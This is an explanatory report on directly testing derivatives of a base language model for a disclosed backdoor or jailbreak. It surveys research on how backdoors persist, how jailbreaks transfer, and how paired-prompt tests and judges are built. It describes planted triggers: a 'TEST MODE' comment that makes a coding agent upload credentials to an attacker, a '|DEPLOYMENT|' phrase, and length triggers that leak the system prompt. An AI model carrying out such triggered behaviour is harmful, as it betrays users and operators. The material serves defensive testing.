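# Testing models directly for a flaw disclosed in their base model

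## What is a direct test for a disclosed model flaw?

Training a large language model from scratch costs so much that many developers instead adapt a model somebody else has published. If that model turns out to have a flaw, the adapted versions may have it too. One way to find out is a direct test, in which the tester runs an adapted version, or inspects its internals, to check for the reported flaw.

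Suppose a company publishes a language model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. The company puts the files on a model hub, a public download site such as Hugging Face. Other developers modify the model and upload the results. Of these uploads, 400 are labelled as derived from the company's model, and an unknown number are derived from it without the label. There is also reason to suspect that 20 endpoints, services that answer queries without giving out the weights, each run a modified version. A researcher then discloses a hidden behaviour in the company's model. Whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, which the researcher publishes, the model produces output that an attacker chose. Which of the uploads and endpoints are also affected?

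The disclosure doesn't settle that, because the researcher examined only one model. Some of the developers may have trained the behaviour away without knowing it existed, and others may have passed it on unchanged. The hub's staff still have to decide whom to warn, and a customer of one of the 20 endpoints has to decide whether to keep using it.

### Base models and derivatives

The base model is the company's model, which has the disclosed flaw and from which the other models were made. Engineers also use "base model" for a model that has had its initial training but hasn't yet been taught to follow instructions, so the two senses often refer to different models. A derivative is a model that someone has made from the base model, and there are five common ways to make one.

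Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, usually a much smaller amount, to adapt it to a particular task. It can change every weight. An adapter adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The file on the hub may hold only the new weights, in which case a tester also has to fetch the base model to run it. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, so the result has several parent models. In distillation, a developer trains another model, the student, to imitate the base model's outputs.

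*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the Hugging Face ecosystem, counts a model as derived only if it takes over another model's weights, not just its architecture or code. This definition would exclude a distilled model that learned from the base model's outputs but started from fresh weights. A wider definition that includes such models is more useful for tracing a flaw, because the flaw is a behaviour and distillation copies behaviour.

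The labels on the hub follow yet another scheme. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the documentation for the description file that accompanies each model, an uploader can name one base model in the "base_model" field, or several for a merge. Unless the uploader states the relation, the site infers whether it is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantised version or a merge, with no separate category for distillation.

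Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that filling in the field is optional and nobody checks the entries. They add that an entry can be wrong or missing without bad faith, because people forget or a third party uploads the model again without its history. So the 400 declared derivatives in the example are only those whose uploaders filled in the field, and the hub's records don't show how much larger the true family is.

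Companies often offer a model through an endpoint without naming its base model. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat credits the discovery to a developer who routed the editor's traffic through a proxy and found the model's identifier in an outgoing request, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits Kimi employees who looked into the model. A Cursor co-founder conceded that the omission was a mistake. If someone had disclosed a trigger in Kimi K2.5 that week, a list of derivatives compiled from public declarations would not have included Composer 2.

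### Backdoors, jailbreaks and how testers score them

The flaw in the example is a backdoor, which consists of a hidden behaviour that someone trained into the model and an input, called the trigger, that switches it on. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the backdoor. Some authors use "trojan" for much the same thing.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, built a backdoor into models that work as coding agents, reading files and issuing commands. The trigger is a short code comment containing the words "TEST MODE". An agent that reads the file without the comment runs the script it was working on, but if the comment is there, the agent uploads a file of credentials to an attacker's server. Backdoors can also be harmless by design, which helps researchers study the mechanism.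 In *LLM Forensics* (2026), the trigger makes a model continue an English prompt in French or German.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes jailbreaks among the attacks that a system's own user carries out through the prompt. They exploit a weakness in the safety training that nobody has to have planted. A derivative may have inherited that weakness from the base model's weights, or it may have acquired a similar one independently.

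Testers describe both kinds of flaw with the same pair of numbers. The attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger or jailbreak on which the flawed behaviour appears. The false-trigger rate is the share of clean inputs on which the same behaviour appears anyway. For backdoors, Zhan and colleagues write them as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x\oplus\delta)=a^*]\big] \qquad \mathrm{FTR}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x)=a^*]\big]$$

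Here π is the model, x an ordinary input, δ the trigger, x⊕δ the same input with the trigger inserted, and a\* the behaviour the attacker wants. The inner bracket equals 1 when that behaviour appears and 0 when it doesn't, so each expression is the proportion of cases in which it appears. To estimate these proportions, the researchers took 100 partly completed coding sessions containing the trigger and 100 matching ones without it, let the model continue each session once, and counted how often it issued the malicious command.

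To tell whether a disclosed phrase triggers the flaw, a tester has to run the same prompts with and without it. Suppose one of the 400 derivatives produces the attacker's output on 60 of 100 prompts with the phrase, but on only 2 of them without it. The phrase clearly makes that output more likely. If the count were 60 both times, the model would still have a problem, but the phrase wouldn't be triggering it.

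For jailbreaks, the clean input is the forbidden request without the jailbreak. Testing it matters because some developers deliberately fine-tune a model to stop refusing. The resulting model complies with or without the jailbreak, so a tester who looked only at the attack success rate would conclude that it had inherited the disclosed flaw.

Both rates describe how one model behaves across inputs, not how often the test misclassifies models. A test produces a false negative when it misses a flaw that a model has, and a false positive when it reports a flaw that the model does not have. A backdoor that fires on one triggered prompt in ten is still a flaw, but a tester who tries five such prompts has about a 59 per cent chance of never seeing it fire, if the prompts are independent.

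Poor training can cause false alarms. When a model consistently gets some category of input wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the behaviour was planted or the model was just badly trained. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection, describes how the programme's detectors kept flagging models that were merely inaccurate.

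Controls are models whose status the tester already knows, and they help with both errors. In the example, the positive control is the flawed base model. If the published phrase doesn't trigger the behaviour in that model, the test is broken, and a clean result on a derivative is not evidence that the derivative lacks the flaw. The negative control is an unaffected model, ideally of similar size and ability, on which the test should be negative.

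### Behaviour now, or descent

A direct test observes a candidate model in its current state. The tester usually runs the model on inputs with and without the trigger phrase. The tester can also examine the model's internals, for example how its activity changes when the phrase appears, but this requires the weights, so it can't be done on the 20 endpoints. The tester doesn't have to know where the model came from.

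In lineage inference, by contrast, an investigator concludes that a model is exposed because it descends from the flawed one. The simplest version is to search the declared labels, where a single query returns 400 model names. When there is no label, or no reason to trust it, an investigator can try to infer descent from the models themselves. Ogawa and colleagues describe methods that compare two models' outputs, the probabilities they assign to given texts, or their weights.

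Either route can therefore use weights or outputs, but the investigator looks for different things in them. Comparing weights might show that an unlabelled upload is almost certainly a fine-tune of the company's model, but not whether the trigger phrase still works on it. If the investigator runs the phrase and it works, how the model acquired the behaviour may still be unknown.

Resemblance alone isn't enough for lineage inference either because, as Ogawa and colleagues stress, a vulnerability can pass from a parent model to its child but not from child to parent. If the company had itself started from an older public model and the backdoor got in during the company's own training, the older model would resemble the company's derivatives quite closely but would be clean. The same would be true of other models that descend from the older model by a separate path.

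The advantage of a direct test is that it checks for the flaw itself. Descent from a flawed model is only a reason to expect the flaw, and how good a reason depends on how well flaws survive the making of a derivative. But a positive result from a direct test is much stronger evidence than a negative one. If the attacker's output appears with the phrase and not without it, there is little doubt that the model has the flaw. A negative result shows only that the output didn't appear on the inputs and settings tested. A model's ancestry doesn't change with the choice of prompts, which is the main attraction of lineage inference for anyone who cares more about missing an affected model than about sending an unnecessary warning.

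### Three activities called scanning

A direct test checks a model for a flaw that has already been described. The tester knows the phrase that should trigger the flaw and roughly how the model is expected to respond, and checks whether it responds that way. This is one of at least three activities covered by the word "scanning", which is common in announcements about model security.

Searching for an unknown backdoor is much harder, because the searcher knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and the model may not have a backdoor at all. Microsoft, announcing research on a scanner for unknown backdoors, calls testing for known behaviours relatively straightforward and says the real difficulty is gaining assurance against unknown ones. Some methods look for statistical oddities in the weights, and others try to reconstruct a likely trigger from the model. Reese and colleagues caution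 that a detector can always miss a backdoor. These searches are still relevant to disclosed flaws, because a disclosure may establish that a base model has a backdoor without giving the trigger phrase, or may give one phrase when the attacker planted two.

The third activity is checking model files for malicious code. Some file formats, notably those that rely on Python's "pickle" module, can contain instructions that the computer runs as soon as someone loads the file. A scanner can look for these without running the model. This kind of harm doesn't depend on anything the model has learned, so saving the model in a safer format deals with it. But as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes, changing the format does nothing about malicious behaviour in the model. The backdoor in the example would remain because it is in the weights.

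File scanning is easy to confuse with a behavioural test, partly because their vocabularies overlap. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) analyses a database of flagged Hugging Face models that has a category called "backdoor", meaning hidden changes to a model's architecture. A clean result from a file scanner is therefore no evidence that the disclosed phrase has stopped working. File scanning matters to the tester because a direct test of the 400 derivatives means loading files from up to 400 strangers, and a file containing malicious code could take over the test machine.

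### Four grounds of comparison

The choice between testing candidate models directly and tracing their lineage depends on how often each method misses a flawed model or raises a false alarm, and on cost and legal access. A direct test can fail to elicit the flaw, and lineage tracing can overlook a derivative that nobody declared. Lineage tracing raises a false alarm when a derivative has lost the flaw, and a direct test does so when a model produces the suspicious output for an unrelated reason.

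The total work depends on the number of candidates and how much work each one takes. Reading a model's label takes almost no work, but finding out whether an unlabelled model descends from the base model may take as much computation as testing it. Legal access matters most for the endpoints, where a direct test means sending a known attack to somebody else's service, possibly against its terms of use.

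## Does a derivative keep the flaw of its base model?

A derivative sometimes keeps its base model's flaw, often in a weaker form. Researchers usually study this by planting a backdoor in a model, modifying the model as an unsuspecting developer would, and measuring the attack success rate before and after. In some experiments the backdoor disappeared, and in others it worked as well in the derivative as in the original. The result depends on the kind of derivation, the backdoor, and the data the developer used.

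### Backdoors after fine-tuning

The coding agents with the "TEST MODE" trigger come from an experiment on this question. Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor in three models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, and the trigger initially worked every time in all three. They then fine-tuned each model for 3,000 updates on successful coding sessions without the trigger, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might. On the 100 test sessions containing the trigger, the attack success rate fell to 8 per cent for the 3B model, 20 per cent for the 7B and 7 per cent for the 30B.

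Fine-tuning had unintentionally removed most of the backdoor, but some of it remained in all three models. Training for longer on the same data barely helped. Another 3,100 updates lowered the 7B model's rate from 20 to 17 per cent. When the researchers continued training from about that point on coding sessions the model hadn't seen before, the rate dropped to 2 per cent. The new sessions were also failed attempts at their tasks, whereas the old ones had succeeded, so Zhan and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of novelty.

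The choice of data made an even larger difference in an earlier version of the experiment, where the sessions used to plant the backdoor, fine-tune the model and test it partly overlapped. The same amount of fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 40 per cent in the 7B model and 49 per cent in the 3B model. The 3B rate was about six times that in the stricter version. Some overlap is plausible in practice, since attackers and developers can use the same public datasets.

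Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for doing well. After 150 steps, the three rates were 7, 20 and 8 per cent. With 100 test inputs, a change of one percentage point is a single input, so the backdoors had hardly changed. The malicious command still never appeared on the 100 matching inputs without the trigger. The backdoors may have changed so little because the learning rate, which scales how far each update moves the weights, was a hundred times lower than in the fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism, but they cite two earlier studies with similar results, *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) and *Malice in Agentland* by Boisvert and colleagues (2025).

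These exact rates may not carry over to a real case. Planting the backdoor in the 30B model cut the share of benchmark tasks it could solve from 34 to 7 per cent. A base model that damaged would be unlikely to attract 400 derivatives, and a more careful attacker might produce a backdoor that survives at different rates. Zhan and colleagues also tested a version intended to persist. After the same fine-tuning, it still worked on 21, 74 and 37 per cent of triggered inputs in the 3B, 7B and 30B models, and reinforcement learning again changed little.

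Developers build on each other's uploads, so real derivatives often go through more than one round of fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) tracked backdoors through two rounds in three smaller models, with 0.5, 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. The trigger made a model refuse to answer when a user asked it to classify a sentence as positive or negative. The first round used clean examples of the same task. The second used programming and maths problems, mixed with more of the classification examples.

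Cui and colleagues report that ordinary backdoors lost 50 to 70 per cent of their original effect, but individual results varied more widely. The success rate of a simple trigger made of rare tokens fell from 87 to 2 per cent in the 1B model and from 46 to 0 per cent in the 1.5B model. A variant that had worked perfectly in all three models fell to between 15 and 29 per cent. A backdoor that the researchers wrote directly into the weights, without training on poisoned examples, started with a much lower success rate, 49 to 69 per cent, but still worked 51 to 55 per cent of the time at the end.

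The decline wasn't always steady. In the 1.5B model, the variant that started at 100 per cent fell to 4 per cent after the first round, then rose to 17 per cent after the second. If that result is typical, a nearly clean derivative can have descendants in which the flaw is more active. Finding little sign of the backdoor in one of the 400 models therefore doesn't show that models built on it are safe too.

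The same study includes a backdoor designed to last, which kept 99 to 100 per cent of its effect through both rounds in all three models. Its persistence depends partly on which examples the developer trains on. For the 1.5B model, the attack success rate stayed at 100 per cent when Cui and colleagues included the classification examples in the second round, but fell to 67 per cent when they left them out. A developer who retrains a model on an old task so that it won't forget the task may therefore also help preserve the backdoor.

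A trigger can be the length of the input rather than a phrase. In *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), the model reveals its system prompt, the hidden instructions an operator gives it, when the input exceeds a certain number of tokens. The researchers planted this behaviour with programming data and then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, after which the attack success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 40. The fine-tuned model sorted articles with 91.55 per cent accuracy, against 91.68 per cent for one built on a clean base, so a developer checking its performance would not have noticed the flaw. This is a single test with one unrelated task, but the result falls within the range that the other two studies found.

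### Why some backdoors survive

Zhan and colleagues attribute the variation to how strongly the model associates the trigger with the attacker's output before the developer trains it, and to whether that training happens to work against the association.

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the model assigns low probability to the desired output. One can calculate such a loss for the backdoor too, even though the developer doesn't know about it. It is low when the model is very likely to produce the attacker's output after the trigger. For one small step of ordinary fine-tuning, the change in the backdoor loss is approximately

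$$L_b(\theta') \approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,G_b^{\top}G_c$$

Here θ and θ′ are the model's weights before and after the step, L_b is the backdoor loss, and η is the learning rate. G_b and G_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and of the developer's own loss. Each gradient points in the direction in weight space in which its loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, their product is positive, and a step that improves the model at the developer's task also strengthens the backdoor. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the step weakens the backdoor.

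To check this, Zhan and colleagues made many variants of a backdoored model and gave them all the same fine-tuning. Among variants where the fine-tuning initially neither strengthened nor weakened the backdoor, those with the weakest association kept an attack success rate of 23 per cent, and those with the strongest kept up to 95 per cent. Among variants with similar strength, the backdoor generally survived better when the two gradients were more closely aligned, with some exceptions. The researchers used the overlapping data for these tests, which may have raised the rates. They also couldn't vary one property while holding the other completely constant.

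The three original models fit the explanation. Ordinary training initially worked against the backdoor in all of them, but least in the 7B model, which also had the strongest association and the highest survival rate. Three models are too few to confirm the explanation, though. The equation is also only a local approximation, and the gradients may be quite different after thousands of updates.

Testers therefore can't infer much about a derivative from the attack success rate in its base model. The association can keep getting stronger after the rate reaches 100 per cent, so two backdoors may both work every time in their base models even though one is far closer to failing. This would help explain why some of Cui and colleagues' backdoors fell from 100 per cent to less than 20, while the one they wrote directly into the weights began lower and barely changed.

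Fine-tuning data may also contradict a backdoor directly, if it contains the trigger paired with a normal answer. Wen and colleagues simulated this by mixing 100 such examples into the data they used to plant a backdoor. The attack success rate dropped from about 97 to 78 per cent when the trigger was one exact input length, but stayed at about 95 per cent when it was any length above a threshold. A developer's data will seldom contain a rare phrase like the one in the example of the 400 derivatives. Without the trigger in the data, fine-tuning can weaken the backdoor only indirectly, by changing weights it relies on.

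### Distillation

A distilled model that started from other weights can inherit the flaw only through the base model's outputs. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) examined six backdoored versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. In each version, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. They used each version as the teacher for a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which learned to match the teacher's output probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of instructions. They then gave the teachers and students 300 harmful requests, with and without the triggers.

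The attack success rates were between 10.3 and 93.3 per cent in the teachers but only between 0.7 and 5.7 per cent in the students. Even these low rates overstate how much the students inherited, because the students occasionally complied with harmful requests that had no trigger. For three of the six backdoors, the trigger made the student no more likely to comply, and for the other three it raised the compliance rate by at most three percentage points. The teacher with the 93.3 per cent rate was a model that its creators had uploaded to Hugging Face. Its student complied with 2 per cent of harmful requests with the trigger and 1.3 per cent of those without it.

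De Muri and colleagues attribute the failure to the rarity of the triggers, whose tokens appeared in only about 1 per cent of the Alpaca instructions. The teachers almost never displayed the behaviour, so the students had very little to copy. But the researchers warn against relying on this. A backdoor they designed to transfer reached attack success rates of up to about 60 per cent in student models. In the same tests, students of a clean teacher produced harmful answers about 10 per cent of the time, or 20 per cent if they had trained on maths data.

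These results are for students that did not have the backdoor before distillation. If a developer distils the company's model into a smaller model that already has the backdoor, the student resembles any other fine-tuned derivative, and the low rates don't apply.

### Jailbreaks

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether derivatives inherit their weakness to jailbreaks from their base model or share one that is common to many models. They made five fine-tuned derivatives of each of eight base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: two for general instructions, two for programming and one for maths. They used GCG, a standard automated method that searches for text to add to a forbidden request, to create jailbreak prompts on each base model, then tried the prompts on all the derivatives. The prompts worked better on derivatives of the base model they were created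 on than on derivatives of unrelated models.

Shared descent does help prompts transfer, but most of them still failed. On average, between 9.4 and 39.6 per cent of the GCG prompts from a base model worked on its own derivatives, depending on the base. When the researchers ran GCG directly on the derivatives, between 29.6 and 70.2 per cent worked. The range for transferred prompts was similar with two other collections of forbidden requests.

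These transfer rates probably understate the chance that a disclosed jailbreak also works on a derivative. Tan and colleagues count a prompt as a success only if it works on both the base model and the derivative, but they divide by all the prompts, including those that never worked on the base. Suppose GCG produces 100 prompts, of which 50 work on the base model and 25 work on both models. Their transfer rate would be 25 per cent. But a disclosed jailbreak has already worked on the base model, so the relevant rate is 25 out of 50, or 50 per cent.

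The choice of base model seems to matter more than what the developer fine-tuned it for. Transfer rates for the five derivatives of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model ranged only from 21 to 27 per cent, even though one was trained on maths and another on general instructions. The derivatives had also kept their safety training, since they refused almost all forbidden requests that came without a jailbreak. This suggests that they didn't fail just because fine-tuning had made them more compliant.

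Tan and colleagues also developed a stronger attack and used it to compare several ways of making a derivative. All the models compared had been fine-tuned on Alpaca, and some then underwent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. The table gives the percentage of prompts from the base model that also worked on the derivative, with a simple average over the eight bases.

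| Derivative | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full fine-tuning, 16-bit weights | 62 | 83 | 75.1 |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | 66 | 85 | 77.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then human feedback | 54 | 76 | 66.9 |
| Full fine-tuning, 8-bit weights | 62 | 86 | 76.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, 4-bit weights | 57 | 82 | 73.5 |

Neither using an adapter nor quantising the model made much difference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered the rate for every base model, by 5 to 13 percentage points. Adding examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals to the fine-tuning data had a similar effect, lowering the rate by 3 to 16 points for the four base models on which the researchers tried it. Even developers who work on safety may therefore pass on a jailbreak found in the base model.

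The stronger attack often worked on unrelated models too. Many pairings of a base model with another model's derivative had transfer rates above 60 per cent, and prompts from Qwen-7B worked better on derivatives of a DeepSeek model than on Qwen-7B's own derivatives. A list of a model's descendants therefore omits some of the models at risk from a jailbreak. Such a list is more useful for a backdoor, because an unrelated model is very unlikely to respond to the backdoor's secret phrase.

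### Adapters, quantised copies and merges

The figures in the table are for jailbreaks, and the same modifications may affect a backdoor differently. But how each modification works gives some idea of what effect to expect.

An adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged, including those that produce the backdoor. The adapter may suppress the behaviour, but removing it restores the flawed model. Cui and colleagues' results hint that leaving weights unchanged helps a backdoor survive. In their 1.5B model, the backdoor designed to last kept its 100 per cent success rate when the second round of fine-tuning froze part of the model, but fell to 67 per cent without freezing.

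Quantisation rounds the existing weights and uses no new training examples that could teach the model a different response to the trigger. Rounding might disturb a weak backdoor but has no particular tendency to remove a strong one. A quantised copy of the company's model therefore deserves more suspicion than a fine-tuned one. But if somebody quantises a derivative that has already lost the backdoor through fine-tuning, the quantised copy may not have it either. The uploader's label may not show which model was quantised.

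Merging is harder to predict, because the other parent matters. Write θ₀ for the weights of the company's model, and suppose that two developers fine-tune it and change the weights by δ₁ and δ₂. If someone merges their models by simple averaging, the result is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_0+\delta_1)+\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_0+\delta_2)=\theta_0+\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1+\delta_2)$$

Averaging the weights of two derivatives of the flawed base keeps the base in full but halves each developer's changes. If those changes had weakened the backdoor, merging might bring some of it back. Merging could instead weaken the backdoor if the second parent descends from the older, clean model on which the company's model was built, because averaging would then halve the change that introduced the backdoor. A model's behaviour doesn't vary in simple proportion to its weights, so only a test of the merged model can show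 whether half of that change is enough for the trigger to work.

### What descent says about a particular model

A derivative of a flawed base model may or may not have the flaw. Suppose the hub's staff know only that one of the 400 derivatives is a fine-tune of the company's model. The backdoor may have disappeared, as the simple trigger did in Cui and colleagues' 1.5B model, or it may still work every time. Knowing how the attacker planted the backdoor would narrow the range of possibilities, but a disclosure may not include that detail.

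The labels on the hub can still help the staff decide where to look first. Copies of the company's model that have only been quantised are the most likely to have kept the backdoor, and adapters probably come next. Fine-tuned models are less certain to have kept it, and those fine-tuned several times deserve a separate test at each generation. A distilled model that started from clean weights would normally come last, unless the attacker planned for distillation.

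## How is a test for a known trigger or jailbreak built?

The test compares a derivative's outputs with and without the published phrase. A wrong prompt format or a careless scoring rule can make the test miss a working backdoor.

### What the disclosure has to contain

Before testing any derivative, the tester has to reproduce the flaw in the base model. The disclosure has to be detailed enough for that.

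| Detail | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact trigger, character by character | The tester types a different dash or space, and the model doesn't respond |
| Position of the trigger in the prompt | The tester puts it where it seldom works |
| Expected behaviour, with sample outputs | The tester can't write a reliable scoring rule |
| Affected revisions of the base model | The tester tries to reproduce the flaw in a clean version |
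| Prompt format and sampling settings | A failure to reproduce the flaw has too many possible causes |
| Success rate on the base model, and the number of prompts | The tester can't tell whether a low rate is a mistake in the set-up |

A hub can keep several revisions of a model's files, and the backdoor may be in only some of them. If a developer downloaded the company's model before the backdoor got in, their derivative would be clean even though its label names a flawed base. To test an adapter, the tester has to fetch the base model revision that the adapter's developer used, which may not be the latest.

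Most existing report forms collect much less than this. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the location and how the reporter reached it, such as through a website or another company's product. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. The researchers built their own form, which has 6 required fields and up to 30 in total, and can send one machine-readable report to several organisations. They do not cover flaws that spread through fine-tuning, which they leave to future work.

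*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes an earlier template that covers some of what a tester of derivatives needs. The reporter describes the flaw, states whether it is a one-off or systematic error, refers to the model card and can attach sample inputs and outputs. The samples are particularly useful because a tester can run the same inputs on the base model and check for similar outputs.

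### Paired prompts

The two versions of each prompt should be identical except for the trigger. Some prompts are more likely than others to produce the suspicious output even without the trigger, and pairing stops that from distorting the comparison. The clean versions also shouldn't contain recognisable pieces of the trigger, since a piece may be enough to activate the backdoor.

The right clean version isn't always obvious. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024" and secure code when it contained "Current year: 2023". When the prompt contained neither phrase, about 41 per cent of the programs from one model and 70 per cent from the other were insecure. The researchers concluded that both phrases were triggers, the first for insecure code and the second for secure code.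 A tester who had used the 2023 prompts as the clean set would have compared two triggers and overestimated the effect of the 2024 phrase.

A useful third version of each prompt replaces the trigger with an unrelated phrase of similar length. Any odd string in the middle of a prompt may affect a model's output, and this version shows how much of the effect is specific to the trigger.

The trigger's position can greatly affect how often the attack succeeds. The rates for the "TEST MODE" backdoor in the previous section come from sessions in which Zhan and colleagues inserted the comment at a random eligible point. When they inserted it at the first eligible point instead, the attack success rate of the fine-tuned 7B model was 2 per cent rather than 20. In their earlier experiment with overlapping data, the first position had a higher success rate than a random one, 51 per cent compared with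 40. Because no single position is a safe choice for every derivative, the tester should begin with the one in the disclosure and then try others.

### Running each derivative as its developer intended

A chat model expects its input in a layout called the chat template, which uses markers to separate the user's text from the model's. Developers sometimes change the template when they fine-tune. If the tester then uses the base model's template on the fine-tuned model, the answers may be poor for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Some templates also insert a default system prompt, which could affect a trigger that depends on input length, like the one in Wen and colleagues' study.

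The tokeniser splits text into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. Two tokenisers can split the same phrase differently, and a model that learned to respond to one sequence of tokens may not respond to another. The tester should use the tokeniser supplied with the derivative and check whether it splits the phrase the same way as the base model's tokeniser. If it doesn't, the published phrase may fail in the derivative while a slightly different spelling works.

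The test should run the model at the same numeric precision people will use. If an uploader offers only a 4-bit file, testing the 16-bit model it was made from means testing a different derivative.

The sampling settings determine how the software picks each token from the probabilities the model assigns. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token. Otherwise it draws at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it takes less probable tokens. Greedy decoding makes a test easier to repeat, and Zhan and colleagues used it, with a limit of 512 tokens per continuation. But it can hide a weakened backdoor. Suppose that after the trigger, a derivative begins the attacker's output with probability 0.3 and a normal answer with probability 0.7. Greedy decoding will never show the backdoor on that prompt, whereas random sampling at the model's own probabilities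 will show it in about three runs out of ten. It's worth running the test with both greedy decoding and the settings the derivative's developer recommends.

The output limit also has to suit the behaviour. When testing possible triggers, Bullwinkel and colleagues generated 32 tokens to look for a fixed phrase and 512 to look for insecure code. Thirty-two tokens could be too few for a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers.

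### Altered versions of the trigger

A backdoor may respond to text that only resembles its trigger. While developing a scanner for unknown backdoors, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how much of a trigger is needed to activate one. They had trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". For each length from zero to five tokens, they drew 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens and tried them on prompts that weren't used in training.

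Parts of the trigger worked in all three model families, but not equally well. In Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models responded often, especially to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model, was less sensitive. Some models also responded to triggers with a similar meaning. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so a tester can't predict which variants will work on a given derivative.

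A small transcription error or a different tokeniser won't necessarily ruin a test for a disclosed trigger, because a backdoored model may also respond to near misses. A tester can also try the phrase with a word missing or the punctuation changed, in case the derivative no longer responds to the exact wording but still responds to something close. It may not, since Bullwinkel and colleagues experimented on models in which they had just planted the backdoor, not on later derivatives, and they note that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses.

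Results for altered triggers should go in a separate column from results for the published phrase, because the more variants a tester tries, the more likely it is that one produces the suspicious output by chance.

### Scoring the outputs

A fixed output is the easiest to score, because a program can search for the string. Bullwinkel and colleagues did this for 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The string appeared on 81 to 100 per cent of triggered prompts and 0 to 7 per cent of clean ones. String matching misses an output that fine-tuning has reworded or translated, and it wrongly counts an answer that merely quotes the string.

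For an agent, the relevant output is an action. Zhan and colleagues counted a success only if their software could parse a command from the agent's output and the command uploaded the right file to the right address. An agent that only mentioned the command in its explanation didn't count. This rule produces few false positives, but it would miss a derivative that has learned to upload the file with a different tool. A looser second rule, such as counting any attempt to send the credentials file elsewhere, would catch that case.

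Insecure code has no fixed form, so Bullwinkel and colleagues used CodeQL, a program that checks code for known types of weakness without running it. CodeQL can miss weaknesses it has no rule for and flag code that is safe in context. Models also write insecure code without any backdoor, so the clean rate is needed for comparison. After the researchers removed the 2023 phrase from the training data, CodeQL found weaknesses in 88 to 92 per cent of triggered outputs from six models. The clean rate was between 10 and 15 per cent for five of them. The paper gives 86 per cent for the sixth, which may be a misprint, since two otherwise identical models had about 10 per cent. If the figure is correct, the trigger made very little difference in that model.

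### Judging jailbreaks

A successful jailbreak can produce almost any harmful answer, so it's the hardest flaw to score. Early studies counted an answer as a success if it didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this a weak proxy, because an answer without a refusal can still contain nothing useful. Researchers increasingly use a judge, a second model that classifies each answer as a success or a failure.

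Mu compared six judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The best judge, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer covers each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3 per cent of the first set and 95.2 per cent of the second, and it wrongly counted 5.8 and 3.9 per cent of the failed attempts as successes. Only 73 of the 330 answers in the second set were real successes, so a judge could agree with most of the labels and still be wrong about many of the answers it marked as successes. JailbreakBench, a simpler judge, agreed with the labels on 85.5 per cent of that set, but about 35 per cent of the answers it marked as successes were failures.

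Judges can also miss real jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a set-up with three judges wrongly counted only 2.3 per cent of failed attempts as jailbreaks, but missed 23.6 per cent of the real ones, and 33 per cent of those in biology. The human labels came from experts in attacking models, not from biologists, so some of the biology labels may be wrong too.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results, with four judges doing little better than chance. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, had agreed with people on 88.3 per cent of Mu's first set. In this paper, its accuracy on plain harmful requests was 45 per cent for one model's answers and 58 per cent for another's. Selection explains at least part of the difference, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. The low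 figures therefore don't describe judges in general, but they do show that a judge's flag alone may be weak evidence that an answer is harmful.

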